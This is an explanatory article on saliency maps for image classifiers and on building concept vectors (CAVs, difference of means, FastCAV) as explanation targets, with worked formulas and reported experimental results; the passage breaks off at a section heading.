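# Concept-based explanation targets for saliency methods in image classifiers

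## What is a saliency map, and what is its target?

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or patch of an image by its influence on one number that a model computes. This number is the map's explanation target. For an image classifier, the target is usually the score of a class such as "zebra", but it can also be a number that represents a concept the classifier has no output for, such as "stripes".

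Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into a thousand categories, which include "zebra" but not "stripes". A user has a photograph of a zebra beside a slatted fence and wants to know where in it the network picks up stripes. A saliency map for "zebra" is not enough to show this, because it may highlight the head, the mane or the grass along with the striped flank, without distinguishing one kind of evidence from another. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) paired stripes with zebras in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they measured how much colours, textures and other concepts mattered to the outputs of two widely used networks. None of those concepts was among the networks' class labels. They also criticised ordinary saliency maps for giving users no control over which concepts the maps pick up.

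### Inside an image classifier

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. A layer's vector of activations for an image is the image's representation, or embedding, at that layer. The vector space containing these representations is the layer's latent space. The final layer computes a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

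Explanations often target the class score rather than the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximise a class score. The probability of "zebra" can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, whereas the raw zebra score does not depend on those other scores.

Most saliency methods also need the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives of the zebra score with respect to each pixel. Each partial derivative is the change in the score divided by the change in one pixel's brightness, in the limit as the change in brightness shrinks to zero. Backpropagation, the algorithm engineers use to train networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass, so finding the gradient takes little computation.

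Two families of network matter for what follows. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across its input. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid whose cells record how strongly the filter responds at each place. Many of these networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of cells, pooling gives $F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, and the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of these means (leaving out a constant):

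$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a network built this way whose last convolutional layer has 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Pooling reduces these 200,704 numbers to 1,024 by discarding position. The right-hand side of the equation recovers position by swapping the order of the two sums, so that the inner sum is each cell's contribution to the class score. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the grid of contributions to the size of the image to get a heatmap. With such maps they located objects in the 2014 ImageNet challenge at an error rate of 37.1%, though their training data contained no bounding boxes. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, had an error rate of 34.2%.

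That equation depends on the class only through the weights $w^c$. Replacing them with any other list of 1,024 numbers gives another score and another map. A concept vector, built from example images, is one such list and later replaces $w^c$.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196. The network flattens each patch into a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch. It adds a learned position vector to every token because the token contains no other information about the patch's location. One extra token, [CLS], doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same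 learned values for every image. The smallest model in the paper has 12 layers and uses tokens with 768 components.

Within each layer the tokens exchange information through attention. Learned matrices turn every token into a query vector and a key vector, and the match between the query of one token and the key of another sets how much the one draws from the other. For [CLS], as Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, write it, the weight on token $i$ is

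$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{[CLS]}}\,K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and the softmax makes the weights over all tokens add up to one. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. After the last layer the [CLS] token serves as the representation of the whole image, and a classifier reads the class scores off it. Training is what makes it a useful summary, a point that *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) makes in its account of the design.

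A heatmap of the [CLS] token's attention weights has no explanation target. The weights do not account for the classifier that sits on top, as Brocki and colleagues point out, so the heatmap would be the same for "zebra" and "fence". Location is also a complication, because a token deep in a transformer may carry information from far outside its own patch. Attention lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on, while a convolution combines only neighbouring positions.

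### The target as a function

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, give the definition that the rest depends on. An explanation target function takes an image and returns one number:

$$\gamma : \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible images. The model sits inside $\gamma$ and stays fixed. A saliency method then takes two inputs, a function $\gamma$ and an image $x$, and returns one score for each feature of $x$. In the ordinary case $\gamma(x)$ is the score or the probability of the class that the model predicts for the photograph in question. The class stays the same when the method alters the photograph, even if the model would by then predict something else.

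The definition does not require $\gamma$ to refer to a class. A gradient method can use any differentiable $\gamma$, including one that measures the similarity between two representations, so Lin and colleagues could apply existing methods to such targets without modification. They give the example of a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Saliency methods ordinarily cover only those ten classes, but a similarity target can cover an eleventh from a few new images of it. A method could also explain a single component of the representation, say the 300th of 768, but this would be a poor target because in general nobody knows what a single component means.

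Changing the target changes the map, even on the same photograph, so a heatmap shown without its target is close to meaningless. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a standard network on a picture of several sheep, and it also detected a cow. The network classified only the white animals as sheep, and the map for "cow" fell on the one black sheep.

### The standard methods

The methods below date from 2013 to 2018, and later work still draws on them. They were mostly defined for class scores, but the formulas here use $\gamma$ instead, with $x_i$ for one input value of the image.

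The plain gradient, due in this form to Simonyan and colleagues, scores an input value by

$$\left|\frac{\partial \gamma(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which reads: how much does the target move when this value changes slightly? For a colour image they kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. The justification is a linear approximation. If the target were a weighted sum of pixels, the weights would state the importance of each one, and close to a given image the gradient plays the part of the weights.

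Input × gradient multiplies the derivative by the value itself:

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial \gamma(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear target. However, any pixel with value zero gets a score of zero, so if zero represents black, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map.

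Both formulas fail where the target has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient assigns the input no importance, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

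$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \gamma\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

An integrated gradients score measures how much of the change in the target between the baseline and the image is due to one input value. In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. In general, the scores over all inputs add up to $\gamma(x) - \gamma(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the target is near zero at the baseline, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. A black image usually meets this condition when the target is a class probability, but it may not when the target is a similarity, because a black image also has a representation.

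SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckle in raw gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivatives at a pixel can swing widely between two images that no person could tell apart. They averaged the map $M$ over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

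The result is the typical map in the neighbourhood of this image. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave maps that looked good, and using more than about 50 copies changed little. Judging the maps by eye is a limitation. The authors conceded that the speckle might be a true description of what the network does, in which case smoothing would make the map prettier but less faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes.

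Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, differentiate the target with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, average the derivatives over each map to get a weight, and combine the maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Roughly, a place scores high if the features active there tend to raise the target. The method generalises the heatmap of Zhou and colleagues to convolutional networks that do not end in global average pooling. Its maps are coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time, and need enlarging. Selvaraju and colleagues state that the target can be any differentiable activation, not just a class score, and they used the method on captions and on answers to questions about images. The target must lie downstream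 of the chosen layer, or the derivatives are all zero.

Removal-based methods such as RISE use no gradients. They hide random parts of the image many times, record the target each time, and score each pixel by the average target over the trials that left it visible. They need only the value of $\gamma$, so they also work on models whose internals are inaccessible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) places RISE in a general framework for removal-based methods. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, still describes RISE as one of the available tools.

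### Concepts, and three questions about them

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and show in example images, such as a colour, a texture or a kind of object. Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of examples, and in some of their experiments they use as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. The pictures need not come from the training data, and the concept need not match any of the classifier's labels. This definition is convenient, but it ties the concept to whatever the chosen pictures have in common, which may include more than the user had in mind.

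Someone who asks about stripes in the zebra classifier may want to know any of three things: whether the network encodes the concept, meaning that it consistently represents striped images differently from other images; where in this photograph the evidence for stripes lies; or whether the classifier uses the concept, so that the zebra score depends on it.

The answers can differ. A network might encode stripes because they help it recognise tigers, but base its zebra score on the mane and the shape of the head. A saliency map for stripes would then correctly highlight the flank, but a user would be wrong to take this as the reason for the label "zebra". The map measures how the pixels affect a stripes score, and its calculation does not use the zebra score. The map might also highlight the slats of the fence, which would be useful evidence of how the network represents stripes but would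 not show that the fence affected the classification.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a classifier uses the concept "striped" by measuring whether a small step in the "striped" direction of a layer's latent space raises the zebra score. Over many zebra photographs, they found the concept important, as expected. *FastCAV* (2025) repeated the test with a faster way of computing the direction and also found that "striped" influences the class. Each test gives one number for a concept, a class and a layer, so it does not show where the stripes are in any particular photograph.

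## How can a few example images represent a concept?

Taking a small step in the "striped" direction requires a concept vector, $v$. To get it, we run example images through the network and combine their representations at one layer. The representation of image $x$ at that layer, $h(x)$, is a list of $d$ numbers.

### One image, an average, a difference

The simplest concept vector is the representation of one reference image $r$:

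$$v = h(r).$$

A user could take a photograph of striped fabric and look for images with similar representations. But the photograph's representation, $h(r)$, encodes everything the network detects in it, including the folds, the colours and the lighting. Another image may have a similar representation because of any of these features.

Averaging over an example set of $n$ images weakens the accidents of each one:

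$$v = \bar h_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i).$$

If we average over $n$ images that include striped fabric, a tiger and a striped fish, the contribution of the fabric's folds shrinks to $1/n$ of its size, while a feature common to all the images, such as stripes, keeps its full strength.

Unfortunately, the common features include those of every photograph, striped or not. Many layers replace negative activations by zero, so all their representations lie in the same corner of the latent space. Suppose a layer has three components, the average photograph has the representation (10, 10, 10), and stripes raise the first component by 2. The mean of the striped images is then (12, 10, 10). Its cosine with (10, 10, 10) is 0.996, where 1 would mean identical directions, so similarity to the striped mean is almost the same thing as similarity to photographs in general. Subtracting the mean of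 a comparison set solves the problem:

$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-.$$

In the example this leaves (2, 0, 0), the effect of stripes alone.

Researchers used this subtraction to edit pictures before they used it for heatmaps. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, credit Larsen and colleagues with "visual attribute vectors", which stood for attributes such as a smile and could be added to the representation of any face. The vectors are used in generative networks such as variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short representation and a decoder turns a representation back into an image. Brocki and Chung trained a variational autoencoder with 400 latent dimensions on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces annotated for 40 attributes, and averaged over 2,000 images per attribute. When they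 added the "smile" vector to a face's representation and decoded the result, the face smiled and its other features stayed mostly the same.

A person can check a concept vector by seeing how adding it changes the decoder's output. An ordinary image classifier has no decoder, so its users have to check the vector another way, usually by testing how well it sorts new images. Brocki and Chung took the idea for their concept score from earlier work in which the dot product with such a vector, $v \cdot h(x)$, detected the attribute effectively.

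### The weight vector of a linear classifier

Kim and colleagues came from the other side: they trained a detector and read the vector off it. They took the representations of an example set and of a comparison set, such as random photographs, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. Such a classifier computes

$$w \cdot h(x) + b$$

and assigns the image to the concept if the result is positive. The points where the result is exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that would be a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The weight vector $w$ stands at right angles to this boundary and points to the side of the concept. Kim and colleagues named it a concept activation vector, or CAV.

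The training method affects the result. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, whereas logistic regression fits a probability of belonging to the concept. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original software fits a linear SVM by default, using a procedure with random steps, so two runs on the same images can give different vectors. Later authors also call the difference of means a CAV, since it too defines a boundary between the sets once someone picks a threshold. In this broad sense, a CAV is any direction in latent space that separates an example set from a comparison set.

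### Why weights and means can disagree

The weight vector and the difference of means both point from the comparison set towards the example set. They can still differ, because training also puts weight on components unrelated to the concept if they help to cancel noise.

In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, stripes raise the first neuron's activation by 1 and don't affect the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). A photograph's overall contrast raises or lowers both activations together, whether or not there are stripes. A detector that uses only the first neuron therefore mistakes a high-contrast photograph for a striped one. Subtracting some of the second neuron's activation removes the effect of contrast and keeps the effect of stripes, so a better detector gives the second neuron a large negative weight even though stripes don't affect it.

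Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, worked out the size of this effect. Let each neuron have independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the shared noise have variance 1 and act along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. All weight vectors of the form $(1, w_2)$ put the two means equally far apart, and the least noisy of them has

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

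If the shared noise moves both neurons equally ($\tau = 45°$) and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, then $w_2 \approx -0.83$. The variance of the detector's output drops from 0.60 to 0.18, and the vector turns 40 degrees away from the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues proved that logistic regression, and an SVM with enough examples, on average score the less noisy vector higher. That vector is a better detector, but it describes less accurately how stripes change the representation.

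Differences in scale between neurons can also make a classifier's weights point away from the concept direction. If one neuron's activations become ten times larger, the concept's effect on that neuron also becomes ten times larger, but an unpenalised logistic regression needs only a tenth of the weight. Suppose a concept raises two neurons equally and the regression gives them equal weights. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by ten makes the concept direction (10, 1) and the weights proportional to (0.1, 1), which are almost 80 degrees apart. Putting all neurons' activations on the same scale before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs often skip this step.

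### Predicting the activations from the label

Their remedy turns the regression round. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each activation from the label, which is $t=1$ for images with the concept and $t=0$ for the rest. The slope of this regression, computed for every component of the representation, is their pattern-CAV:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h, t]}{\sigma_t^2},$$

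where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Each component has its own regression, so none can get a weight just for cancelling noise in another. Noise that is independent of the label drops out on average.

For yes-or-no labels, the pattern-CAV is the difference of means, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ be the shares of images with and without the concept, and let $\bar h$ be the mean over all images. The average label is $\alpha_+$. An image with the concept deviates from it by $1-\alpha_+ = \alpha_-$, and an image without the concept by $-\alpha_+$. The covariance is the average product of the deviations in activation and label, which gives

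$$\mathrm{cov}[h,t] = \alpha_+\alpha_-(\bar h_+ - \bar h) - \alpha_-\alpha_+(\bar h_- - \bar h) = \alpha_+\alpha_-(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-).$$

A label that is 1 with frequency $\alpha_+$ and 0 otherwise has variance $\alpha_+\alpha_-$. Dividing the covariance of $h$ with the label by this variance leaves $\bar h_+ - \bar h_-$, the same vector that Brocki and Chung used in their autoencoder.

To compare the vectors in classifiers, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in the data. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, and brightened 20% of one age group in a collection of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each recognisable by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. Because they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they measured how the concept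 changed the representation and treated this change as the true direction. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of an SVM were in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on all three datasets, although the SVM separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference between representations with and without the concept.

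Another experiment did not depend on cosines. The networks had learned the planted timestamp and brightness as shortcuts to the class. Pahde and colleagues retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept vector, so a more accurate vector should remove more of the shortcut. They then measured accuracy on test images that all carried the planted feature:

| Network and planted feature | Uncorrected | Corrected with SVM weights | Corrected with difference of means |
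|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The difference of means did better in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet18 on brightness, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlate with brightness. For a real artefact, the plasters visible in some of the skin photographs, the choice of vector made little difference to accuracy, partly because two of the three networks hardly relied on the plasters.

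Classifier weights are a sensible choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for that. A heatmap needs a different vector, because if the weight vector has a large weight on a neuron that only tracks contrast, a heatmap for stripes will highlight pixels that affect contrast.

### FastCAV and a common formula

*FastCAV* takes the mean of all the images in both sets, draws the vector from there to the mean of the example set, and scales it to length one. With $n_+$ examples and $n_-$ comparison images, the vector before scaling is

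$$\bar h_+ - \bar h = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-).$$

This is again the difference of means multiplied by a number, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Concept Activation Vectors*. FastCAV and the pattern-CAV are therefore equally accurate as detectors when each uses its best threshold.

The *FastCAV* experiments therefore also test the difference of means on modern networks. They used 60 images per concept, mostly textures, and 60 random photographs. Computing a FastCAV vector was on average 46 times faster than training an SVM, and accuracy on new images was about the same, for example 0.89 against 0.87 on ResNet50 and 0.82 against 0.81 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The cosine between the two kinds of vector averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network, or angles of roughly 25 to 35 degrees. With the same concept images but new random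 photographs, the FastCAV vectors had cosines of 0.60 to 0.83 with one another, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM vectors.

In theory, a detector can do better than the difference of means by correcting for correlated noise. If both sets follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear detector is Fisher's discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the true means. With few examples, the correction tends to reduce accuracy. A layer with 100,000 components has a covariance matrix with ten billion entries, and 120 images are far too few to estimate it. Fisher's discriminant was less accurate than FastCAV on seven of the eight networks tested. On ResNet50, it scored 0.72 and FastCAV scored 0.89.

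Schnoor and colleagues connect the two approaches through ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If the columns of $X$ are the representations of $N$ images and $y$ lists their labels as $+1$ or $-1$, the weight vector is

$$w = \left(\frac{1}{N}XX^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,Xy.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ describes how the components vary together, and inverting it cancels correlated noise. When $\lambda$ is large, $\lambda I$ is much larger than $XX^\top$, so multiplying by the inverse of their sum is nearly the same as dividing by $\lambda$. The vector then points nearly along $Xy$, the sum of the examples minus the sum of the comparison images. For sets of equal size, this is the direction of the difference of means. Increasing the penalty therefore moves the vector from the detector's direction towards the difference of means.

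All these vectors depend on the comparison set. Schnoor and colleagues consider this a neglected weakness, since the choice of "random" images is rather arbitrary. To show how serious this could be, they manipulated a CAV to push the sensitivity scores of chosen classes towards whichever sign they wanted.

### How many examples are enough?

For a difference of means, the number of examples needed follows from two quantities. Let $\mu_+$ be the mean representation over all possible images of the concept. Each example differs from it by some deviation, and $V$ is the expected squared length of this deviation, which equals the sum of the variances of all components. In an average of $n$ independent examples, each deviation counts with weight $1/n$, so the expected squared error is

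$$n\cdot\frac{V}{n^2} = \frac{V}{n}.$$

The other quantity is $D$, the distance from $\mu_+$ to the general mean of all photographs. The true concept direction is an arrow of length $D$, and the estimate is this arrow plus an error with a length of about $\sqrt{V/n}$. In a space with many dimensions, a random error is almost always nearly at right angles to any given arrow. The two then form the sides of a right-angled triangle, and the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

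$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + V/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{V}{nD^2}}}.$$

The table uses the illustrative values $V=1$ and $D^2=0.25$, which were chosen for convenience and not measured in any network. The middle column assumes that the general mean is known exactly. The right-hand column assumes a comparison set that is the same size as the example set and varies as much, which doubles the error. The doubling agrees with Schnoor and colleagues, who show that the covariance of the vector is the sum of one term for each set.

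| Number of examples | Cosine, general mean known | Cosine, comparison set of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Going from 1 to 10 images helps far more than going from 30 to 60. The calculation assumes that the examples are independent and typical of the concept. Ten frames from one video are not independent, so they help little more than one image. The calculation also assumes that the variation spreads over many directions. If a few directions dominate, the error may happen to point toward the concept or away from it, and the cosine will vary more from one example set to the next.

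The *FastCAV* measurements suggest that real layers can be noisier than the illustration assumed. For ResNet50, vectors built from the same 60 concept images but different sets of 60 random photographs had an average cosine of 0.82. If concept images vary about as much as random ones, the same reasoning gives a ratio $V/D^2$ of about 17, compared with 4 in the illustration. Reaching a cosine of 0.94 would then take around 130 examples. This is a rough estimate from an average over many concepts and several layers. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60 images per concept, because accuracy on three networks stayed high when more than 60 were used. High accuracy is easier to reach than a precise direction, since a vector can be some way off the true direction and still sort most images correctly. The demonstrations on vision transformers described later use 10 and 30 images.

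Random comparison images are usually easy to get, so it makes sense to use many. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, for several ways of computing a CAV, that the variance due to the choice of random images falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number, and they confirmed this on images, tables and text. Kim and colleagues recommended repeating the whole procedure with fresh random sets and averaging the scores. With the difference of means, repetition gives no steadier a vector than pooling the random images, because averaging the vectors from ten sets of 50 gives exactly the vector from all 500. Adding random images does not reduce the error that comes from the concept examples. In the illustration, the expected cosine with ten pictures of stripes cannot exceed 0.85, however many random images are used.

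### Features that all the examples share

Averaging removes only what differs between the examples. If every picture of stripes shows an animal on grass, the vector will also contain a grass component, and adding more such pictures will not reduce it.

Suppose a grassy background shifts the representation by a vector $b$ and stripes shift it by $s$, and the two effects simply add up. If a share $p$ of the examples and a share $q$ of the comparison images have grass, the difference of means tends to

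$$s + (p-q)\,b$$

as the sets grow. With $p=0.8$, $q=0.2$, and $s$ and $b$ equally long and at right angles, the cosine between this vector and $s$ is 0.86 even with unlimited images. The formula also suggests two remedies. The user can vary the backgrounds of the examples, which lowers $p$, or add pictures of plain animals on grass to the comparison set, which raises $q$. The grass cancels when the shares are equal. Training a classifier instead is no cure, because grass helps to separate the two sets and so receives weight.

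Such mixtures are hard to avoid when features occur together in the world. Brocki and Chung give the example of face photographs, where the representations of "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" are intertwined. Pahde and colleagues' argument covers only noise that is independent of the concept, and they leave separating correlated concepts to future research. The source of the images also matters. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that vectors for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when the images came from different datasets.

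An unexpected result in *FastCAV* may have a similar cause. On chest X-rays, the detectors separated images with a finding from random images better than from images whose reports ruled the finding out. *FastCAV* suggests a sampling problem in the negative images as the explanation. Random X-rays may also differ from the examples in ways other than the finding, which would make them easier to tell apart. High accuracy against random images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a concept vector represents only the concept.

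### The layer, and concepts the model never learned

A concept vector is specific to the layer that produced it, because each layer has its own latent space, often with a different number of dimensions. A concept may also be easier to find in one layer than in another. Simple concepts such as colours and edges tend to appear in early layers, and more abstract ones near the output. *FastCAV* tracked textures in the four blocks of a ResNet50 and ranked concepts by how early and how well the detectors could find them during training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in all four. A user who wants a vector for stripes would benefit from trying several layers and keeping the one where the vector best separates held-out images with stripes from those without.

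For a convolutional network, researchers must also choose whether to keep information about position. Kim and colleagues join all the cells of the feature maps into one vector, which has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 components for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. Stripes in the top left corner then activate different components from stripes in the bottom right, so if all the examples have stripes in the middle, the CAV describes stripes in the middle. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Nicolson and colleagues found this dependence on position in CAVs. Global average pooling shortens the vector to 2,048 components and removes most of the dependence.

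The formulas give a concept vector even when the model does not represent the concept, because any two sets of images have a difference of means. If the network represents both sets in the same way, $D$ is close to zero and the vector mostly reflects chance differences between the chosen images. With $V=1$, $D^2=0.01$ and 30 examples, the cosine with the true direction is only 0.48, but users cannot tell this from looking at the vector or the heatmap it produces.

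The usual test is whether the vector separates new images of the concept from new random images. The images must be new because, in a layer with 100,000 components, some hyperplane will almost always separate 120 images perfectly, whatever their labels. If accuracy on new images is close to chance, Kim and colleagues conclude, as does *FastCAV*, that the layer has not learned the concept well enough.

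That conclusion can be premature when the vector is a difference of means. In one layer of ViT-B/16, *FastCAV* found a concept that an SVM detected with 95% accuracy and the difference of means with 55%, which is close to chance. The means probably lay close together compared with the spread of the images. The two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and in most of those cases the difference of means was more accurate. Both methods also assume that a single direction can capture the concept. If vertical and horizontal stripes form separate clusters in latent space, their mean may lie between them, where there are no striped images. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore described a concept as a region of latent space instead of a direction. A user with a few dozen pictures would do well to train a linear classifier too before deciding that the network does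 not represent the concept.

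## How does similarity to a concept vector produce a saliency map?

To produce a saliency map for a concept vector $v$, we first compute the concept score, a single number that measures how similar a photograph's representation is to $v$. A saliency method then uses this score as its explanation target and computes how the score depends on each pixel.

Brocki and Chung proposed this in 2019 for variational autoencoders, which have no classes and so no class scores to explain. Given a trained network, their procedure is:

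1. Compute $v$ as the difference between the mean representations of the example set and the comparison set.
2. Encode the photograph $x$ and take the dot product with the concept vector: $s(x) = v\cdot h(x) = \sum_k v_k h_k(x)$.
3. Differentiate this score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k v_k\,\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative on the right measures how component $k$ of the representation changes with pixel $i$, and $v_k$ is the weight of that component in the concept. In the three-component layer used earlier, subtracting the comparison mean left $v = (2, 0, 0)$, so the concept score is twice the first component, and the map highlights pixels that would alter that component if changed. In a real layer, the map is a weighted sum over hundreds of components.

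### A class score with averaged weights

An ordinary class score has the same form. If the classifier's last layer takes $h(x)$ as its input, the zebra score is $w\cdot h(x) + b$, where $w$ is the weight vector for zebra and $b$ is a constant. Replacing $w$ with the concept vector $v$ and dropping $b$ gives the concept score. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so code that computes a gradient map for "zebra" can compute one for "stripes" by using $v$ in place of $w$.

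The weights have different origins, though. Training adjusts $w$ over many passes through labelled data until the zebra score tends to beat the other class scores on pictures of zebras. Nobody trains $v$, which is just an average. Writing the average out, with $x_i$ for the examples and $x'_j$ for the comparison images, gives

$$v\cdot h(x) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h(x_i)\cdot h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h(x'_j)\cdot h(x).$$

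The concept score is the photograph's average dot product with the examples minus its average dot product with the comparison images. The saliency map is therefore the average of the maps for the photograph's similarity to each example, minus the same average for the comparison images, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, produced nearly the same map for networks that match photographs of the same face, landmark or hotel. Their map shows which regions of one image make it similar to another. To find what was typical of a whole class, they paired an image with every other image in the class and added up the resulting maps. For one hotel, the summed map highlighted the headboard. In 1,000 pairs of face photographs, the ten largest of the 512 components accounted for less than 30% of the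 similarity, so a map that used only a few components would miss most of what makes two images similar.

Because $v$ is an average rather than a set of trained weights, a concept score of zero does not mark a learned boundary between striped and plain images. It also means that scores for different concepts are comparable only if the user gives the vectors the same length, since doubling the length of $v$ doubles both the score and the map.

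### Faces and hats

Brocki and Chung tested their method with the CelebA autoencoder and the attribute vectors described earlier. The encoder shrinks a 128 by 128 pixel image to a 4 by 4 grid with five convolutional layers before it computes the 400-component representation.

The last step used two modified forms of backpropagation, which differ from ordinary backpropagation at the network's ReLUs, the units that replace negative values with zero. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU whenever the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative gradients. Rectified Gradient, from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), blocks a gradient unless its product with the activation exceeds a threshold.

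The maps clearly highlighted eyebrows and hats for the corresponding concepts. For "smiling", Guided Backpropagation emphasised the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient emphasised the teeth and cheeks. The same concept vector and photograph can therefore give different maps depending on how the gradient is computed. Brocki and Chung judged the maps by eye and showed the images with the highest concept scores, which are probably the easiest cases. They also cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so a crisp outline of a face in its maps may have little to do with the concept.

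Their second experiment used concepts without ready-made labels. The data recorded the activity of up to 16,573 genes at 267 spots in a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb. They arranged each gene's values as a small image. For each of three tissue layers, they started from a gene known to be active there and averaged the representations of the 50 genes most correlated with it. In the examples they show, the saliency maps mostly highlighted the matching tissue layer.

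### The black square

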